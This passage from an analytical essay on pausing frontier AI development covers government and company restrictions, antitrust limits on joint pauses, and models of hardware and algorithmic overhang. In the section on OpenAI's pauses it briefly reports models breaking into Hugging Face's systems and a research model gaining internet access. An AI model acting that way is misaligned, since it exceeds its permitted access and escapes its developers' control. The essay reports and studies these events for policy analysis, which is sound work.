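| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September 2026 | Ended on 1 October | 11 days | New safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | November 2026 | Due to end in January | At least 6 weeks | Still in force |
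| Anthropic's halt to general release of new frontier models | Autumn 2026 | No end date | – | Still in force |

### Orders and export rules

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. In April it listed the changes that would end the block, and OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on April 28. Italians got essentially the same product back within a month. The same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and that block lasted much longer.

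President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests to the government, but it did not limit what they could train. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The government's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in the same week as the order, kept working under a new name. A testing institute is a minor legacy, but its survival fits Higgs's observation that agencies can outlive the measures that came with them.

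The chip export rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, was stricter. It would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia and some allied governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

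The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within earlier limits, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Chinese officials responded by discouraging or holding up purchases, because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead. The restriction had given China a reason to build up its own suppliers, and that reason remained after it was lifted. This is the clearest case in the AI record of a formal reversal that only partly restored the earlier situation.

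By the summer of 2026, the administration that revoked Biden's order was itself restricting models. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and release it in restricted tiers, because its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Both companies host their models, so restoring access was technically simple. Nolan writes that the government made these decisions with few rules and little transparency, so it is hard to say what condition, if any, Anthropic met to end the suspension. The episode shows that a government can undo deregulation about as easily as regulation when neither rests on a statute.

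### Statutes that changed before they took effect

Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, and its requirements were due to start in February 2026. After businesses complained, the legislature delayed them until the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before any company had to comply, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that relies more on telling people when an automated system affects an important decision about them. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

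The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and dozens of large European firms had asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

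Repealing or delaying these statutes took longer than revoking an executive order, as expected from the argument about veto points. But both changes came when the laws were new. The compliance industry that might have defended them was still small, and firms that had not yet spent much on compliance had little to lose from repeal. A statute that had applied for ten years would be a better test of whether restrictions become more difficult to reverse over time.

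Several AI restrictions are still in force. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, has applied since January 2026. The United States still restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges the country to "hold the line" in a September plan, which he repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

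Most of the restrictions that have lasted require little of the companies that could lobby against them. California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, and by then the legislature had dropped much of what the industry would have fought. Chip controls are the exception, since they cost Nvidia a good deal of revenue. They have lasted, in a looser form, because many politicians in both parties see them as part of the rivalry with China. That rivalry helps preserve the controls because they mainly restrict China, whereas rivalry is usually a reason to end a restriction.

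### OpenAI's pauses

The only halts to frontier training so far have been self-imposed by companies. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time and restarted those it could make safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

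A separate restriction applied to Astra, a model OpenAI was developing. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, which it defines partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) committed the company to pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra*, published 25 days after the announcement, on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described the safeguards for its release.

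On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

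The second pause is some evidence that the first ended too early. In August OpenAI had described new controls that isolated its riskier jobs from the internet, and about a month later a model reached the internet anyway. But OpenAI had only started to introduce some of those controls, and it kept many jobs on hold until it had moved them to safer systems. Restarting too soon is also less harmful for a company that can stop again within days than for a government that needs a new law. A company may run a high risk of ending its own pause too early, but the mistake does less harm if the company notices it before anything serious happens.

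Some restrictions outlasted these pauses. OpenAI resumed training under tighter rules than before, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Whether this counts against pausing depends on whether the rules were overdue, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that they were.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. Steven Adler, a former employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needs predictable pacing that others can verify.

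### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it maintained that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model. The start date moved from November to January, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

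Amodei delayed training to secure model weights and improve alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

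Anthropic has also halted the general release of new frontier models, and some news reports conflated the two decisions. The halt has no set end date and will last until the company has improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, which had fallen short of the standard it wants for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing both the halt and a restriction on staff use of one model as "costly delays". As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

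Both main restraints were still in force on 5 December, so nobody yet knows whether they will end on time. Anthropic may extend the pretraining delay past its end date, and it will judge for itself whether it has met the test for ending the halt to releases. Investors will be watching both, as Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the delay continues past January, it will provide early evidence of whether a listed company can hold back a model for long while its rivals continue developing theirs.

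### Pledges to pause

A company that promises to pause under some future condition gives up nothing until that condition is met, and it can rewrite the promise before then. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3, from February 2026, removed that commitment. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The policy still provides for delay in some circumstances, mainly if Anthropic judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

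This reversal came after 29 months and needed no vote outside the company. Anthropic's argument has some force, since a careful developer that stops alone may just be replaced by a careless one. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. By the time it weakened the pledge in 2026, the company had much more revenue at stake and its models were much closer to the abilities the pledge covered, so the pledge was more likely to matter.

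OpenAI's pledge did take effect. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development once a model reaches the critical level. That wording allowed some Astra training to continue under stricter security while other work stopped. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject their safety advisers' recommendations. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may be stricter, but a company that revises its rules just after they first restrict its work is a poor guarantor of a pause of any length.

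### Mild rules and a short history

So far, AI restrictions have been easy to undo. Elections, lobbying and rivalry ended or weakened most of the government measures and Anthropic's pledge. The restrictions that ended because someone met a condition were among the shortest. As in the DNA moratorium, whoever judged the condition wanted the activity to resume. Italy's regulator preferred a lawful ChatGPT to none, and had asked for specific changes that OpenAI could make in weeks. OpenAI wrote its own conditions for resuming training.

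The record up to December 2026 does not show that a strict AI ban would be easy to lift. No government has halted frontier training by statute, so there are no cases of the indefinite legal ban that Barnett worried about. The record would look the same even if half of all such laws became permanent. A rule adopted in 2022 would be only four years old, even if it went on to last a century.

Most of the measures in the table also required reports, paperwork, licences or a few weeks' wait, so few people had much reason to defend them. By contrast, frightened voters would support a ban that followed a disaster. The politics that undid rules in 2025 may already be changing. Johnson describes the midterm elections of November 2026 as partly a backlash against AI and data centres, and the House Democratic leader has promised to make AI regulation a priority.

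The record is more informative about companies' voluntary pauses, and it gives no support to the fear that they become permanent. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the company still had its staff, chips and customers when they ended. A bigger concern with voluntary pauses is that they will be too short to solve the problems that caused them.

### Starting a joint pause

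Companies have been much more willing to ask for the ability to slow down together than to actually slow down. The 2023 open letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

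The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Their reason is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but each loses by slowing alone. It also reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, which gives many people outside the companies a stake in continued development.

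It would also be hard to check that rivals had stopped. In June, Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a developer who quietly continued could inherit the lead (Quartz, 2026). Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal did not look like a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence against that reading.

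Antitrust law could be an obstacle for American companies that want to pause AI development together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI, argues that a joint pause has that form because rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

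The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement, which is why OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pauses raise few antitrust questions. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another. It is in between if each signs separately with a shared auditor, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

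The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for breaking the deal, would also prove an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits by state attorneys general that a friendly federal government could not stop.

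No court has ruled on a joint AI pause, so it is unclear how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Even without that obstacle, competition gave companies enough reason not to pause. New guidance from the federal antitrust agencies could reduce the legal risk. A law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove it, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

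A statutory pause would also be harder to end than one that a company's managers can lift. Amodei has suggested legislation that would let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. If the centre could also end a pause, companies could lawfully stop together and later resume without Congress having to act again.

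## Hardware and algorithm overhang when a pause ends

No matter who ends an AI pause, companies will probably resume with better chips and algorithms than they had when they stopped, because chipmakers and researchers will have kept working. If this overhang of unused hardware and methods is large, companies could train models far more capable than their last ones soon after the restart. In the worked example, this danger is part of h, the harm that lifting a pause adds, and a large enough h makes deploying at once the better choice.

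The usual way to measure overhang is in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Let H be the factor by which hardware grows each year and A the factor by which algorithms improve, counting only growth that continues during the pause. After T years, the effective compute available to developers has grown by a factor of

(H × A)^T

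Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, puts the 2023 growth rate at roughly sixfold. Sales are not the same as the total in use, but Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so 2.5 is a reasonable stand-in for growth in that total. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic gains of about sixfold a year.

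| Length of pause | Hardware and algorithms both continue | Only hardware continues | Both continue at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| One year | 15 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Three years | 3,375 | 16 | 58 |

At "half speed", each factor takes two years to grow as much as it used to in one, so the yearly figure is the square root of 15. The results depend heavily on the algorithmic estimate. With the threefold rate that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, the one-year figure in the first column would be 7.5.

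Without a pause, effective compute would also have grown about fifteenfold in the year, and companies would have used it as it grew. These numbers are therefore not evidence that a pause makes AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. The worry is that after a pause, companies would use a year's growth all at once.

Algorithms account for about two-thirds of the yearly growth here, measured on a log scale. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. A pause that stops only the largest training runs therefore lets algorithmic progress, the larger source of growth, continue at least partly.

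It is unclear how much algorithmic progress would continue during a pause, because many improvements depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs might discard that design, which would make the overhang smaller than the formula suggests. If they guessed its value and kept it, most of the benefit would arrive as soon as the limit was lifted.

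### Belrose's case against a sudden restart

Nora Belrose's argument against a pause starts from how researchers make AI systems behave well, which is by testing a model, correcting what goes wrong and trying again. This works while each model is only modestly more capable than the last, and the previous, well-tested generation can help. After a large jump in capability, researchers may get only one attempt, because they might be unable to correct a system much more capable than themselves and all their trusted AI systems. Belrose attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps.

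Most proposals for a pause leave chip development alone, partly because the same chips serve video games and scientific research. Belrose, writing in 2023, used the trend from 2006 to 2021, when the performance that a dollar of graphics chips bought doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, hardware would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause and 256 times better after twenty years. (These figures are far below the ones in the table because they leave out better algorithms and the growing number of chips.)

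A government could lift the limit slowly, but Belrose doubts that it would. By then, political parties would be fighting over when to end the pause, with little regard for the state of safety research, and countries outside the pause would be catching up, creating pressure to end it quickly. Even a gradual restart would give developers new computing power faster than they would have received it without a pause.

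This argument is hard to reconcile with another common objection, that a country or company that pauses will lose its lead for good. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, compares two simple models of what happens after a restart. In one, a lab that paused soon returns to an underlying curve of possible progress, which means a dangerous jump but little lasting loss. In the other, the lab resumes at its old speed from where it left off, so there is no jump, but a one-year pause puts it a year behind permanently.

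So the same property that would make a pause effectively reversible would also make its end risky. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two models but doesn't know where, so a lab could suffer some of the harms of both.

### Whether labs could catch up quickly

The jump could be smaller because the pause would reduce demand for chips. AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for some specialised chips, so manufacturers might build fewer factories and spend less on new designs if their largest customers stopped training. Investors and students would also turn to other fields. The strength of this effect depends on what the pause covers. If companies are still allowed to run and sell existing models, they will keep buying chips for that, and a ban on the largest training runs may hardly affect chipmakers.

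Labs also learn by doing progressively larger runs. Stein-Perlman points out that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a lab that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A lab returning from a three-year pause might in theory have 3,375 times the effective compute and still waste much of it on problems it would have met one at a time without the pause. It would also have missed the revenue, user data and research help that new models would have brought during those years.

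A reply on the forum LessWrong suggests judging the remaining risk by how much the pause reduces the time safety researchers need with advanced models. A pause reduces that time only if labs then use up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken two years without a pause. Researchers lose nothing if a restarted lab also takes two years, but if it takes four months, they lose 20 months of the most valuable testing time. Whether the pause was worth it then depends on what they learned while it lasted. Anyone who expects the last stretch to take only a year even without a pause should expect less time to be lost.

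A stronger version of the overhang argument holds that developers should race, so that the best AI always needs most of the world's chips and no spare computing capacity builds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, respond in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book. They reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might soon find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster successors run. Training also creates an overhang, because the chips used to train a model can run copies of it afterward. If a model took 4,000 chips to train and each copy needed four to run, the same chips could run a thousand copies.

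Yudkowsky and Soares add that racing does nothing about what they see as the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about what its designers want. This is a good answer to people who want to speed up, but a weaker one to Belrose, who wants many small steps, because thresholds would make large steps more dangerous too. A lab that multiplied its effective compute by 15 in one run could cross a threshold that it would have approached more slowly, with some warning, in four smaller runs.

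### The search for a historical case

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang, meaning a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then rose quickly back towards its old line because an important input had kept improving.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose little between 1939 and 1963, then rose rapidly for two years, starting with the first record set by a jet-powered car. World War II had produced jet engines, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds did not quite reach the earlier trend, and progress then stalled again. Few people were spending serious money on fast cars, and Heninger suspects that in a more important field somebody would have used a jet engine sooner.

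Other possible examples of overhang were weaker. Growth in the capacity of fibre-optic cables paused and then caught up, but the pause came from a technical difficulty, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol producers' costs fell suddenly once they could use 13 years of improvements in industrial methods. Heninger could not find figures for the costs themselves. Advocates of lighter rules for nuclear power hope to get back to the construction costs of the 1960s, but they don't predict that costs would fall to where the trend of the 1960s would have taken them by now.

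Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace, if governments lifted the ban at all.

Readers discussing the article on LessWrong raised warships as a possible case of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly ended the building of battleships, and after it lapsed in 1936, one dataset shows the American navy growing from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Heninger examined the figures and found something that looked like overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data, which mix warships with support vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Even if the data were reliable, wartime shipbuilding would be enough to explain the growth.

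Aircraft improved a great deal while the treaty limited ships, and much of the American wartime building effort went into aircraft carriers. After an AI pause, companies might likewise build something other than a bigger version of the models they had stopped training, and tests designed for the old models might miss its dangers.

All this lowers the chance of a dramatic jump, though not by much. Governments have rarely stopped a technology, let its main input keep improving and then removed the restriction completely, so overhang has had few chances to appear. A lab can also use extra chips more easily than a car builder can use a jet engine, since much of the lab's existing code will run on them.

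### Danger from operating a model and danger from advancing

The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes it possible to see what the disagreement over overhang depends on. The model follows a lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, under which this stage lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. (Gan notes that many other estimates are far lower.)

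The lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research, and its total quadruples every year. At full speed, half of the total goes to capabilities research, which would be 50 chips if the lab had 100. A lab that starts a year late has 400 chips. If it uses an eighth of them for capabilities research, it has the same 50 chips and passes every milestone exactly a year after the lab that never waited. Gan calls this the replay identity. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the late lab would need a fifth of its total.

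After a pause, a lab that follows the development path it would have taken without one has an overhang but doesn't use it to catch up. It can use one-eighth of its chips for that development and give the rest to safety research and customers.

Danger in the model comes from two sources. Operating a model of a given capability carries some risk every month. Advancing to a more capable one carries a risk for each step, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

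danger per month = (danger of operating + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Slowing down increases the operating risk because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. It does not change the total risk from the steps. If safety research achieves nothing, a lab that cuts capabilities research to 7.7% of its computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing, but that the lab stops completely for a year at the beginning and then returns to its usual half share. After the pause, it has four times the computing power, which doubles its research speed in Gan's scenario. By Gan's formula, it then finishes the stage in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end by only about 5 months. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points because the lab spends the pause with a fairly safe model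 and then spends less time with the dangerous ones.

So in this model, the rapid catching up that Belrose fears reduces the risk. This result depends on a step being equally dangerous at any speed. Gan says catching up could add risk if the monthly danger of advancing rises more than in proportion to speed. For example, if the danger rises with the square of speed, a lab that makes the same progress twice as fast runs twice the total risk from its steps. Belrose's point about trial and error is a reason to expect an effect like this, since a faster lab has less time to test each model before it builds the next. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

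The timing of a pause matters as well. Gan first works out the value of waiting for a lab that doesn't catch up and simply repeats its old path afterwards. A month's pause is worth

(safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of operating the current model

At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, where 1.386 is the total danger that corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value then falls, because the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. It turns negative at about month 16 of 18. A lab that waits for clear warning signs could therefore stop too late to help, unless it also switches off its most dangerous model.

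Delaying a pause is sometimes better than pausing at once. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to begin a year-long pause is around month 9. Waiting until then would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once. That reduction is small given the large risk of failing to stop at the right moment.

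### What keeps running in a partial pause

Most actual proposals stop only part of development, and the AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of them. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate that may be slightly too low. The delay stops one large training run, but the company's researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and work on existing models, so most of the inputs to the next model keep improving.

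A waiting period before companies may use a new model to develop future ones, like Anthropic's 14-day experiment, has a larger effect. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation.

| Restriction | What stops | What keeps running | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | One large training run | Other research and development | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for new models | Use of the newest model to improve AI | Training, and research with older models | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
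| 60- to 90-day waiting period | The same, for longer | The same | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Most experiments and training | Service to customers, safety research, and capabilities work within the cap | About a year |

The waiting-period estimates assume that companies apply the rule repeatedly as models improve, so a 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a single six-week delay. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer version could start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

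The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which describes an illustrative company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on customers. A 15% cap from January 2027 would force such a company to move most of its research chips to other work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement.

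All these figures come from one group's model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and the group says the uncertainty is wide. The ranking seems more trustworthy than the dates. A company that delays one activity while everything else continues will make up nearly all of the lost time, unlike a company that loses most of its research chips.

A cap also creates some overhang. If the illustrative company raised the share of its computing power used for capabilities research straight from 15% back to 64%, the computing power for that research would immediately more than quadruple, even without new chips.

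### How better algorithms wear a pause down

Overhang can also end a pause from below. As algorithms improve, a fixed amount of hardware can train better models, including hardware that inspectors have not found. If a secret project has a fraction f of the computing power behind the best model at the start of the pause, and algorithms improve by a factor of A each year, the project can match that model after

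T = log(1/f) ÷ log(A) years

At sixfold yearly gains, a project with a tenth of the computing power needs about 15 months, and one with a hundredth needs about two and a half years. These times are a little over half as long as those at the slower rate Carlsmith cites. If a ban on research halved progress on the log scale, these times would double. The formula assumes the project learns about new methods as quickly as everyone else, which is likely if researchers keep publishing.

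Governments could lower the legal limit as algorithms improved. To keep up with sixfold yearly gains, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. At the speed used in the breakout example, a month-long run at the original limit takes about 96,000 H100 chips, while one at the lower limit takes about 450. Inspectors might find every site with 96,000 chips, but 450 would fit in an ordinary data centre, and growing chip sales would add more sites of that size each year.

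Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that this problem has already begun. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a legal threshold set there could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. With sixfold yearly efficiency gains, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress, after which the government would have to lower it again.

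The day after the disclosure, backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, asked what it meant for Plan A, which would let algorithmic research become public on the theory that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use it. If frontier models need so little computing power, unwatched clusters may become dangerous much sooner than the plan allows for. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more. That weakens the point for late 2026, but if algorithms keep improving at anything like the recent rate, the plan probably gains only a year or two.

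A limit based on results would not weaken in this way, because a more efficient algorithm would reach the same limit with fewer operations. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which labs would set common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. It doesn't capture gains from the second phase, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could improve a model considerably without exceeding the limit. Only the lab can see the loss, so inspectors could look for a secret project's data centre but could not check its model against the limit from outside.

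### Ways to reduce the jump

Governments could restrict chips and research as well as training. If hardware stopped growing, H in the formula would be 1, and a three-year pause with sixfold annual algorithmic gains would end with a 216-fold overhang instead of a 3,375-fold one. If limits on research also halved algorithmic progress on the log scale, the overhang would be about 15-fold. The MIRI draft treaty takes this approach, restricting dangerous research and monitoring chips. These limits also slow the erosion of the pause. However, they widen the ban to affect people who use chips for other purposes, and they require more intrusive policing of what researchers may study and publish.

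A lab can use the overhang by moving computing power to safety research. In one of Gan's policies, the lab spends a year doing only safety research, then follows its original development path with an eighth of its chips and keeps the rest on safety. Under Gan's central guess about how productive safety research is, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. A version that takes less from customers begins with seven and a half months of safety research, then assigns 21% of the chips to capabilities research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

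Those results depend on a guess about how productive safety research would be. If it were half as productive as assumed, no policy could keep the danger under Gan's monthly ceiling without more than a year's delay. Belrose would also object that safety and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so a lab could end up improving its models while officially making them safe. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy, but would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities work escape the limit. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Dean and Larsen argue on their proposal's website that their basic method of checking companies' reports would not be reliable enough if companies had strong incentives to cheat,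 but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Hidden research of that size would still be a large addition for a company under a 15% cap.

The third remedy is to lift the limit in stages. Stein-Perlman recommends raising the limit gradually, or auditing training runs, over ending the limit all at once. Suppose a three-year pause leaves a 58-fold overhang, the half-speed figure in the table, and growth then returns to fifteenfold a year. If the government tripled the limit on effective compute every three months, the limit would rise 81-fold in a year, and companies would use up the overhang in about two years and five months. Without a pause, effective compute roughly doubles every three months, so Belrose is right that even this schedule is faster than normal. If the government raised the limit no faster than fifteenfold a year, companies would never use up the overhang, and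 the delay would be permanent.

A government that restarts development in stages therefore has to choose how much of the lost time to make up, and going faster leaves less time for testing. It can make that choice after seeing how the first few stages go.

Lifting a pause in stages and planning a shift to safety research both require someone to remain in control after the pause ends. If a treaty collapsed in a crisis, or a court struck down a limit, the whole overhang would be released at once. Restrictions on chips would still help then, because companies couldn't train on hardware that hadn't been built. Supporters who expect a pause to collapse or be struck down therefore have the strongest reason to include chip restrictions from the start, even though these make a pause harder to adopt and slower to undo.
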